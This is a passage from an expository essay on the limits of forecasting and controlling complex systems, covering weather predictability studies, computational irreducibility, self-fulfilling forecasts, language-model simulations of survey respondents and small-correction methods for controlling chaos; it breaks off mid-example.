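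According to *The real butterfly effect* (2014), it is still an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have a finite horizon. In a real fluid the sum must also stop somewhere, because viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies. The evidence therefore supports a slightly weaker claim, about errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with those eddies. The difference hardly matters to forecasters, since nobody will measure the wind at every centimetre of the atmosphere.

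In simulations based on the laws of physics, the horizon does level off as the initial error shrinks. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran ICON, a conventional weather model, from sets of five slightly different starting states. They used ten sizes of initial error, from today's level down to a thousandth of it, and measured how long the forecasts took to drift apart by a set amount. The horizon lengthened steadily as the error fell to about a tenth of today's level, as the simple formula predicts. With smaller errors it lengthened less and less, levelling off at 12 to 13 days.

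Thunderstorms play a large part in this. According to Selz and Craig, tiny errors grow fastest where moist air is rising and can scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The errors then spread outwards and grow until they affect weather systems across the planet. The figure of 12 to 13 days depends on how much error the user will tolerate, and it comes from runs that all began from the weather of a single date in June 2021. Still, forecasts can improve, since today's errors are about ten times larger than the level at which reducing them further starts to bring diminishing returns. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in large-scale features may often be what limits regional forecasts, and those are much easier to reduce than errors in individual clouds.

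### A possible 30-day horizon

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit using GraphCast, a neural network that takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Because GraphCast is differentiable, Vonich and Hakim could calculate how a small change to the starting state would alter the errors in a later forecast. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until the forecast followed the weather that actually occurred.

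The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 cases run with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days, by a common standard that requires a correlation of 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal conditions. Ordinary machine-learning forecasts meet that standard for about nine days, according to tests in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026).

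Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that suitable starting states exist. They argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state would let a model follow the real atmosphere for a month.

One objection is that machine-learning models may leave out the process that limits prediction. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig gave a model called Pangu-Weather tiny errors in its starting conditions. After three days, its measure of spread between forecasts was about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. Their 2026 study covered six machine-learning models, including GraphCast, and none behaved consistently like the physics-based one. Some showed no rapid early error growth,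 and others showed it only because of numerical noise. In two cases, the noise vanished when Selz and Craig ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

Models designed to produce a range of forecasts do not clearly solve the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them and concluded that they struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. At a scale of 400 km, however, only NeuralGCM started with a small enough spread to test this properly. It failed to reproduce the growth, but the evidence on the other three models is weaker.

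Vonich and Hakim have a reasonable answer to this objection. Their adjusted forecasts followed the real atmosphere, not another run of GraphCast, so leaving the rapid growth out of GraphCast may be correct, because small-scale errors affect the large scales only weakly. But this answer holds only if the adjustments made the starting states more accurate, and they might instead have compensated for faults in GraphCast.

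The follow-up study gives reason to take that second possibility seriously. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself for each forecast. By fitting about 90,000 numbers, equivalent in number to 0.25% of the model's parameters, they again reduced the ten-day error by 86%. A close match to the later weather therefore doesn't show whether the original error was in the starting state or in the model.

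Vonich and Hakim then tried to separate meaningful correction of the starting state from overfitting to GraphCast by accepting a change only if it also improved the forecasts of Pangu-Weather. This reduced the improvement in GraphCast that came from the starting state alone from 79% to 31%, while the improvement in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. Much of the original gain was evidently specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result shows a longer natural limit, because they can't tell meaningful correction from overfitting. The two-week horizon remains unproved, but the result isn't good evidence for a horizon of a month.

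### Processes without a shortcut

Even if a traffic office knew the exact state of the city and the exact rules by which every driver behaves, it would still have to work out what happens next. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its result faster than running every step.

He developed the idea with *cellular automata*, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the *elementary* automata, each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, numbered 0 to 255.

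Some complex systems can be predicted without simulating every step. Under rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. A cell will be on after 1,024 steps if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right is on at the start.

Rule 110 is barely more complicated. A cell will be on at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is on now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all on. No comparable shortcut is known, and mathematicians have proved that the rule is *universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting pattern it can carry out any computation a computer can. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so no general method can always determine whether a given pattern will ever appear under rule 110.

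Continuous systems can have the same property. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990), Christopher Moore described systems with as few as three degrees of freedom, such as a particle moving in a suitably shaped landscape of forces, that can imitate any computer. The digits of the particle's position serve as the computer's memory, and its motion shifts and changes them. Asking whether the particle will ever enter a certain region is then like asking whether a program will ever stop. Such questions can be *undecidable*, meaning that no method answers all of them correctly, even if the starting position is known exactly.

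Perfect measurement would make an ordinary chaotic system predictable, but it would not remove the unpredictability in Moore's result. However, the result concerns questions with no time limit. There may be no general way to find out whether a species in some model will *ever* die out, but running the model for 100 steps shows whether it dies out within that time. The construction also relies on digits far beyond the decimal point, which the slightest noise would change in a real system.

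The claim that natural systems are irreducible is a conjecture. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, attribute it to Wolfram, who suggested it to explain why complex systems are so hard to model. A rule's universality doesn't prove the conjecture, because universality concerns what the rule can do from specially built starting patterns, and typical patterns may be easier to predict.

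"Most" dynamical systems are irreducible. *Prediction* (2010) explains that this means a system drawn at random from all possible systems will be irreducible with probability 1. Similarly, most long sequences of coin tosses have no description shorter than the sequence itself. But scientists don't choose their systems at random, and the ones they study often have a lot of structure.

### Prediction by coarse-graining

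Israeli and Goldenfeld replied to Wolfram that people rarely want to know every detail. They looked for simpler rules that describe a cellular automaton's large-scale behaviour. Summarising a row of cells in blocks and then applying the new rule had to give exactly the same result as running the original rule on all the cells and then summarising the outcome.

Rule 146, which produces irregular patterns, is an example. Under this rule a cell is on at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on now, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. The row can be divided into blocks of three cells, each labelled "full" if all its cells are on and "not full" otherwise. A block is full three steps later only if it and the blocks on both sides are full now, so this summary of the row follows a very simple rule of its own. A run of full blocks loses one block from each end every three steps,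 which makes it easy to calculate when the run will disappear.

In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld report simplified rules for 240 of the 256 elementary automata. Rule 110 was among them, so a system can be undecidable in detail and still have predictable large-scale features. They could not tell whether the other 16 had no simplified rule or they had not searched far enough.

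The count shows only that each of the 240 rules has *some* predictable description, which might not be the one anyone wants. In the example above, "not full" covers seven of the eight possible blocks, so the summary discards nearly all the variety of the original pattern. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes that a predictive theory may depend only on finding the right level of description. This is too optimistic as a general rule, because the level that allows prediction might leave out what a controller cares about. The approach works very well for the air in an office, where nobody can follow the individual molecules, but the temperature and pressure are easy to predict and are what people want to know.

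Weather models seem to benefit from coarse-graining too. Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a simplified system, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained some neural networks on the complete system and others on only the slow variables, at longer time steps. The networks trained on the complete system reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the other networks. In the coarse-grained version, errors grew about eight times more slowly.

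Hassanzadeh and colleagues say this happens because the coarse-grained networks capture the average effect of the fast variables without their fast-growing errors. They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions for different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0. The Pangu-Weather comparison is harder to interpret, because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times as many steps and each step can add error.

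A model that forecasts well in this way can still misrepresent the system. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it reconstructed the past with useful skill for 6.5 days. This is practically impossible with the physical equations, because friction and mixing erase information and tiny errors grow very rapidly when the equations are run in reverse. The network could do it because the coarse-grained data had lost much of the fast, small-scale motion that makes the atmosphere irreversible.

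### Lorenz's two kinds of predictability

In 1975 Lorenz distinguished two meanings of "predicting the weather". Predictability of the *first kind* is the ability to forecast a system's path from its starting state, such as whether it will rain in Paris next Tuesday. Predictability of the *second kind* is the ability to forecast how the system's statistics will respond to a change in its conditions, such as how much more often it will rain in Paris if the Atlantic warms by two degrees.

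The second kind can last long after the first is lost. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January because the sun is higher. This forecast barely depends on the starting state. In terms of the horizon formula, errors have grown as large as they can, so the forecast describes the range of possible states rather than a single one.

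This kind of forecast has its own difficulties. Lorenz's 1963 equations for convection, which later became a test case for steering chaotic systems, include a number $r$ that represents the strength of the heating. Lecture notes from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describe how chaotic and periodic behaviour alternate as $r$ increases, so a small change in the heating can replace an irregular pattern with a regular one. In a system with several attractors, the two kinds of forecast overlap, because the starting state may still affect the system's long-run behaviour.

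A model can also be good at short-term forecasts and bad at predicting how a system responds to changed conditions. Machine-learning models learn from records of the atmosphere under past conditions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the detail lost in coarse-graining may matter most for long-term climate simulation, and they cite idealised models with missing variables that failed to reproduce the response to changed conditions. A model's success with next week's weather is therefore only weak evidence that it can predict the effects of a policy over decades. Forecasting societies has the further problem that people may react to the forecast itself.

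### Steering beyond the forecast horizon

Because errors grow, a controller can't set a system going and rely on it to reach a chosen state much later, but it may still be able to control the system by correcting it repeatedly. If errors double every two days and the controller measures and corrects the system once a day, each error grows by only about 40% before the next correction. The controller then needs to forecast only one day ahead, though it also needs enough power to make the corrections.

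If there is a finite limit on how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, no improvement in instruments will let anyone choose the weather on a particular day next month with a single action today. A controller would have to keep intervening as new errors grew to the scale it was trying to control. It might have to act every few days for a large weather system, but would have to act within hours or less for a single thunderstorm.

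Irreducibility removes shortcuts for comparing plans. A traffic office with a fast computer can simulate tomorrow's rush hour before it happens, but it has to run the whole simulation again for each toll scheme. The office also can't simulate every detail of a city that includes the office's own computers. A controller that only reacts, like a thermostat, avoids much of this computation.

Undecidability rules out a general method for checking that a policy will never lead to a bad state, but not guarantees in particular cases. Designers can make such guarantees easier to obtain. For example, engineers can wire a set of traffic lights so that two crossing roads never have a green light at once, and they can verify this without predicting how any car will move.

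Controlling the odds depends mainly on predictability of the second kind, so it can remain possible when nobody can forecast the system's path. A city that uses a toll to limit jams still needs a model that correctly predicts the toll's effect, or enough experience with similar tolls to do without one.

Influence is harder to identify, because in a chaotic system nearly everything has distant effects. Waving an arm today may change which storms occur next month, but nobody can tell whether it makes a storm over Paris more or less likely, so it can't be used to steer the weather.

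## Forecasting and simulating societies

A society is harder to forecast than the atmosphere, even with a good model of how individuals behave. Unlike the weather, people react to predictions about themselves. For example, drivers can respond to a forecast of heavy traffic on a bridge by taking another route. People also copy one another, so two societies that start out alike can end up with different fashions or governments. And they invent things that nobody foresaw.

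In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea that history follows laws that let scholars predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover, because anyone who could state a future discovery in detail would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on such discoveries. To predict in 1985 how drivers would choose their routes in 2025, a planner would have had to foresee satellite navigation on mobile phones.

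Popper accepted that social scientists can make conditional predictions, such as how a rent ceiling would affect the supply of flats. His argument also allows forecasts about new knowledge that don't describe its content. Someone can reasonably expect batteries to get cheaper without knowing which chemistry will lower the price. The argument therefore limits a forecaster more when the outcome depends on the details of an invention than when it depends only on the invention's rough effect.

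### Copying in a music market

History runs only once, so nobody can normally check whether a hit song would become a hit again if history were rerun. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this by running several histories in parallel. On a website built for the study, 14,341 people, most of them under 25, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many people in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

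The experiment ran twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the eight worlds listed them from most to least popular, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. Chance alone would have produced some differences between worlds, because each world in the first run recorded only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. But in both runs, a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second run.

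Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. They conclude that learning more about the songs or the listeners could not by itself have removed this uncertainty, because indistinguishable groups of listeners produced different hits from the same songs. Early downloads depended partly on luck and attracted later ones. This is an example of *path dependence*, which San Miguel and colleagues illustrate with the QWERTY keyboard.

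Comparisons between the two runs are weaker evidence than comparisons within each run, because participants were randomly assigned only within runs. The share of women rose from 36% in the first run to 74% in the second. People may also click on whatever is at the top of a list even if they don't care how popular it is. Salganik and colleagues acknowledge that real markets have advertising, critics and friends who talk to one another, and they expect social influence to be stronger there than on their website.

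### Predicting individual lives

The Fragile Families study has tracked children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents, and researchers have published more than 750 articles from its data. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used the data to test how well anyone could predict what happened to these families.

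Competing teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit", or perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer was laid off or took part in job training. The teams saw the true outcomes for half the families and built models to predict the rest. Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

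The organisers scored each team on families whose outcomes it had never seen, with the measure

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average among the families the teams had trained on. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average, and a score of 0.05 means it was 2.5% smaller.

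A simple benchmark, using standard regression with four variables, was only slightly worse than the best entry and beat many of the others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, her marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The entries' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth, so the teams mostly failed on the same families. Better algorithms therefore seem unlikely to have helped much with these data. Other data might have helped, since the organisers left out genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy.

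A forecast of a rare event can be useful even if its $R^2$ is low. Suppose half of all families have a 2% risk of eviction and the other half have a 10% risk. A forecaster who knew every family's exact risk would still have an $R^2$ of only about 0.03, because most families in both groups avoid eviction. Yet a city that could afford to help only half the families would prevent many more evictions by using that forecast. Salganik and colleagues point out that some researchers measure understanding by causal effects instead of by prediction. A government can know, for example, that rent support lowers evictions on average without knowing which families it will save from eviction.

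### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He thought any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Two papers from 1954 argued that a forecast can change what people do without making itself wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered forecasts of prices, and Herbert Simon considered forecasts of elections, where a poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog.

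The argument is easy to follow with a forecast of traffic. Suppose a city announces each evening how many cars will cross its main bridge in the next morning's rush hour. If it announced nothing, 8,000 cars would come. If it announces $\hat{y}$ cars, the number that come is

$$R(\hat{y}) = 9{,}000 - 0.5\,\hat{y}$$

so every extra 1,000 cars in the forecast keeps 500 away. If the city announces 8,000, only 5,000 cars come and the forecast is wrong. But if it announces 6,000, exactly 6,000 come. This is a *fixed point*, a forecast that comes true after everyone has reacted to it.

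Fixed points exist under quite general conditions. If the bridge can carry at most 10,000 cars, then a forecast of zero can't be too high and a forecast of 10,000 can't be too low. If the number of cars also changes with the forecast without jumps, then some forecast in that range must equal the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the same proof as a drawing exercise, in which any line drawn from the left side of a square to the right without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal.

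The assumption about jumps matters. Suppose every driver uses the same app, which recommends the bridge if the forecast is 6,000 cars or fewer and a detour otherwise. If 8,000 cars come when the app recommends the bridge and 3,000 when it recommends the detour, no forecast can come true. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the sociologist Richard Henshel and others think smooth reactions are so unrealistic that the 1954 result rarely applies. This seems too strong for large groups. If 10,000 drivers each have their own idea of what counts as too much traffic, their combined response will be close to smooth even though each driver switches abruptly.

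Finding the fixed point is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole function $R$, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Trial and error sometimes works. If the city starts by announcing 8,000 and then announces each count as its next forecast, it sees 5,000 cars, then 6,500, and each error is half the size of the last. But if drivers react three times as strongly, so that $R(\hat{y}) = 15{,}000 - 1.5\,\hat{y}$, the fixed point is still 6,000 and the same procedure moves away from it. A forecast of 7,000 brings 4,500 cars, and announcing 4,500 then brings 8,250.

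Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general version of this condition, which Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 for machine-learning models that are repeatedly retrained on new data. The retraining converges if people react weakly enough to the model, relative to two properties of the error measure. For the bridge, with squared errors, 1,000 extra cars in the forecast must change the traffic by fewer than 1,000 cars.

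The 1954 result also concerns a single known response, whereas a real economy is uncertain. Jordan extended the question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980). He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

A forecast can also have more than one fixed point. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and bank customers who fear a run are trackers. If each customer withdraws their money only when they expect most others to, a forecast that everyone will withdraw can come true, and so can a forecast that nobody will. A forecaster whom everyone believes can then bring about either outcome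 by predicting it.

A forecaster can become more accurate either by learning how people behave or by changing their behaviour to match the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the second method steering. For example, if a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and puts it at the top of the page, the visitor becomes more likely to click on it. The site's record of correct predictions would then overstate how well it understands its visitors.

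### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Policies cause the same difficulty as forecasts, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that economic models fitted to past data are therefore unreliable for predicting the effects of new policies. The relationships in the data partly reflect what people expected under the old policy, and a new policy will change their expectations.

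The trade-off between inflation and unemployment is a standard example. Suppose that the unemployment rate $u$, in per cent, depends on inflation $\pi$ and on the inflation people expected, $\pi^e$, as follows:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Suppose people have expected 2% inflation for years, and actual inflation has varied a little around that. In the records from those years, unemployment was half a percentage point lower when inflation was one point higher. A government relying on these records might raise inflation to 4% to bring unemployment down from 5% to 4%. This works until people come to expect 4% inflation, and then unemployment returns to 5%. The records were accurate, but they came from a period when nobody expected the policy.

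Lucas's remedy was to model what a policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and to derive people's responses from that. Many such models assume *rational expectations*: people expect what the model itself predicts. These expectations are again a fixed point. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* traces the idea from the papers of 1954 to John Muth's work in 1961, and adds that Modigliani and Simon both viewed rational expectations negatively. Their doubts seem reasonable, since the assumption requires every household to have knowledge of $R$ that a professional forecaster may never acquire.

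Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a related observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Goodhart's law* holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. Suppose a city judges its traffic office by the average speed at 40 road sensors, because higher speeds there have always coincided with shorter journey times. Engineers can then meet the target by giving longer green lights to the roads with sensors, which slows journeys elsewhere. The regularity fails here because speed at the sensors no longer indicates journey times across the city, whereas in Lucas's argument it fails because people's expectations change. Neither problem can be found in the old data, which were collected before anyone used the regularity for control.

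Private firms can also weaken a regularity by relying on it. In 2005 Ben Bernanke, then an adviser to the US president, called a national fall in house prices unlikely, saying, "We've never had a decline in housing prices on a nationwide basis" (quoted in Helbing and Balietti, 2010, *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics*). That record came from a period of more cautious lending. If lenders also conclude that a national decline is unlikely and make riskier loans as a result, that decline becomes more likely.

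### Language models as simulated people

One response to Lucas is to simulate individual people and see how they react to a new policy. In a traditional *agent-based model*, each simulated person follows explicit rules, so the modeller has to know in advance which factors will matter. Since about 2022, researchers have also asked language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, to answer as a particular person would.

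Park, Zou and colleagues ran one of the most thorough tests, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took part in economic games and experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the survey questions, games and experiments. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and asked it to answer as that person.

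The first version of the study became well known for reporting that its simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later (*Conditional Endorsement*, 2026). The revised version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and makes such a figure easier to interpret.

| Method | Survey answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
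|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for every person | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for every person would already score 75% on this scale. A simulation given only a person's age, sex, race and similar details scored barely higher. The interviews added information about individuals, but much less than 85% would suggest if the baseline were zero.

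The simulations did worse on behaviour than on opinions. In games where people divided or invested real money, no simulation predicted a person's choices better than the group average did. Park and colleagues also compared simulated and real results in five published experiments. The best simulations ranked the effects by size well, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made them about five times too large. Five experiments are too few to say much about others. But if the pattern held for tolls, a traffic office might correctly pick the best of ten schemes and still expect it to remove five times as many cars as it would.

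Simulated people are also too alike. Even when they were given interviews and survey answers, their responses varied only 87% as much as those of the real participants, and their opinions were too consistent with one another. This matters more when they interact. Simulated drivers with nearly the same tolerance for traffic, for example, might all react to a forecast at once, causing sudden swings that a real city would not have because its drivers' tolerances vary more. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents in long simulations can drift towards uniform behaviour, so the problem may get worse over time.

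Later studies have compared language models with simpler methods. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a specialised model that estimates how different groups answer survey questions. On unseen questions from surveys it had trained on, about 4.5% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. This was a small improvement over a statistical model based on demographics (5.1%) and over giving every group the national result (5.6%). On a separate set of new questions, the specialised model did worse than two general-purpose ones.

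Critics say that researchers often test social simulations the wrong way. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) criticises most earlier work for checking only whether simulated behaviour looked plausible or agreed with controlled experiments, and not checking predictions against events. *SocioVerse2* (2026) compares language-model agents with older rule-based simulations to see whether the same group behaviour appears. This is a sensible first check, but two simulations can agree and both be wrong about a society. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for audits, which would check whether a result survives reasonable changes to the model or the wording of its instructions.

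Tests on past events have a further weakness, because the language model may have been trained on accounts of those events. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* acknowledges that agents may replay real events from the training data. If a simulation correctly "predicts" the effect of a toll introduced ten years ago, the model may only be reproducing reported results.

The most convincing test would be to publish a forecast of an untried policy's effect and later compare it with the result. Researchers have simulated untried policies, including a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents, but there seems to be no well-documented case in which such a forecast preceded the policy and proved accurate. Park and colleagues cite promising evidence that simulations can sometimes predict the results of previously unseen interventions, but most experiments of this kind measure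 how separate individuals respond to a question or message. A toll, by contrast, affects a whole city for years, and drivers also respond to what other drivers do.

A simulation can be useful without passing this test. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes work with emergency planners. It concludes that simulations are most likely to be worth the effort when the situation recurs, staff can observe it directly, and planners can change the things the simulation varies and discuss its results in practical terms. Under these conditions they can find out fairly quickly when the simulation is wrong, which they could not do with a simulation of a country in 2050.

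### Expert forecasts over decades

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Most of the forecasts covered only the next few years.

Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose things that change slowly, namely which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would see their borders change. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they had no advantage on borders, even in the short run. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders than for nuclear weapons.

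This is some evidence that long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, but slow-moving subjects are the easiest to forecast. If a border has a 1% chance of changing each year, it has a 78% chance of surviving 25 years unchanged, so a forecaster who always predicts no change will usually be right. It is harder to say which borders are at greater risk, and the specialists did that no better than anyone else.

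The nuclear result also depends on very few events, since only a handful of countries have acquired the bomb since 1988. Tetlock and colleagues tested how fragile it was by rescoring the forecasts under imagined histories. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022, but a nuclear war before then would have eliminated it.

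## Keeping a chaotic system within bounds by small corrections

Small changes to a chaotic system grow large, which makes long forecasts fail but also allows a small push to have a large effect. Someone who keeps observing and correcting the system can therefore steer it with very little force. How much of the system's own behaviour remains depends on whether the controller wants it to follow a particular path or only to avoid unwanted states.

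### Correcting errors faster than they grow

To hold a chaotic system to a chosen path, according to San Miguel and colleagues, a controller will probably need feedback with a higher *gain* than the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. The gain is the strength of the correction relative to the error. If a deviation $e$ grows at the rate $\lambda$ and the controller pushes it back at the rate $k$, then

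$$\dot{e} = \lambda e - k e = (\lambda - k)\,e$$

and the deviation shrinks only if $k$ is greater than $\lambda$. In traffic where errors double every five minutes, $\lambda$ is about 0.14 per minute, so the corrections must work at a rate of more than 14% of the deviation per minute. Feedback half as strong would only slow the growth, so that errors doubled every ten minutes. San Miguel and colleagues mention exceptions, in which carefully chosen feedback works with an arbitrarily small gain. They also give a similar rule for systems that change by random jumps, where the controller has to respond faster than the typical time between jumps.

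A controller with a high gain can still use little force. The push is the gain multiplied by the deviation, so it stays small if the controller corrects deviations early. A person balancing a broom on one hand needs only small movements, as long as they are quick.

### Replacing chaos with a cycle

In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Ott, Grebogi and Yorke turned this idea into a general method. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many cycles that it could repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. They are all unstable, so the system passes close to one, follows it briefly and moves away. The method is to choose one of these cycles, wait until the system comes near it, and keep the system there with small adjustments to some setting.

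The *logistic map*, a simple model of an insect population, shows how this works. If $x_n$ is the population in year $n$, as a fraction of the largest possible, then next year's population is

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

where $r$ measures how fast the insects reproduce. At $r = 3.9$ the population is chaotic. A population of exactly 0.744 would stay the same from year to year, but this fixed point is unstable, because each year multiplies a small deviation by about −1.9. A population 0.01 too high this year will be 0.019 too low next year and 0.036 too high the year after.

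Suppose the controller can change $r$ slightly from year to year, for example by supplying food. Near the fixed point, a deviation $\delta x_n$ and an adjustment $\delta r$ together produce

$$\delta x_{n+1} \approx -1.9\,\delta x_n + 0.19\,\delta r$$

The right-hand side is zero when $\delta r$ is about ten times $\delta x_n$. If the population is 0.01 too high, the controller raises $r$ by about 0.10, to 4.0, for one year. The formula is approximate, so a deviation of just under 0.001 remains, and the next adjustment is less than a tenth as large.

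A controller that can change $r$ by at most 0.10 has to wait until the population comes within 0.01 of the fixed point. The logistic map spends very roughly 1 or 2% of its time that close, so the wait would typically be several dozen years. Ott and colleagues found that the average wait grows as a power of the precision required. In the logistic map, halving the permitted adjustment roughly doubles the wait. They also tested the effect of noise on a chaotic system with two variables. Small bounded noise did not disrupt control, but occasional large shocks pushed the system away from the fixed point, and it then moved chaotically until it came close enough for the controller to bring it back.

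The method doesn't require equations for the system. Ott and colleagues showed how to find the cycles, and how the system behaves near them, from a record of a single measured quantity. Within a year, experimenters had used the method to switch a physical system between two cycles at will. Ott and colleagues saw this flexibility as an advantage of chaos, because one chaotic system can do the work of several regular ones, and they speculated that the brain might use it.

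If the method succeeds, though, the insect population is the same every year. The controller can choose from many cycles, but the system has lost nearly all its variety. That improves a machine that should run smoothly, but it would be a poor way to look after anything kept for its irregular behaviour.

### Yorke's game of survival

Some systems work better when they are chaotic. *Partial control of chaos* (Capeáns, Sabuco and Sanjuán, 2018) gives the example of a type of combustor that is more efficient in its chaotic regime. But the chaos may be *transient*, meaning that the system behaves chaotically for a while and then escapes to another kind of behaviour. For example, the combustor's flame goes out, or a species in an ecosystem dies out. The controller must then prevent the escape without suppressing the chaos.

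Aguirre, d'Ovidio and Sanjuán (2004), in *Controlling chaotic transients*, studied this task as a game that James Yorke, one of the inventors of the 1990 method, had suggested to them. It uses the *tent map*, in which a position $x$ between −1 and 1 moves at each step to

$$T(x) = 3(1 - |x|) - 1$$

The middle third of the interval maps to positions above 1, and from there the system diverges to infinity. If the starting position is random, about 2% of paths are still inside the interval after ten steps. An adversary also adds a disturbance of up to 4/9 in either direction at every step. The controller sees each disturbance and may respond with a push of at most 2/9, half the adversary's limit.

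The controller can still keep the system within bounds forever by always returning it to one of four safe points, at ±4/9 and ±8/9. The map takes each of them to either 2/3 or −2/3, halfway between two safe points. If the system is at 2/3, a disturbance can move it anywhere from 2/9 to 10/9, and every position in that range is within 2/9 of a safe point. A short run starting from 0.444 might go as follows.

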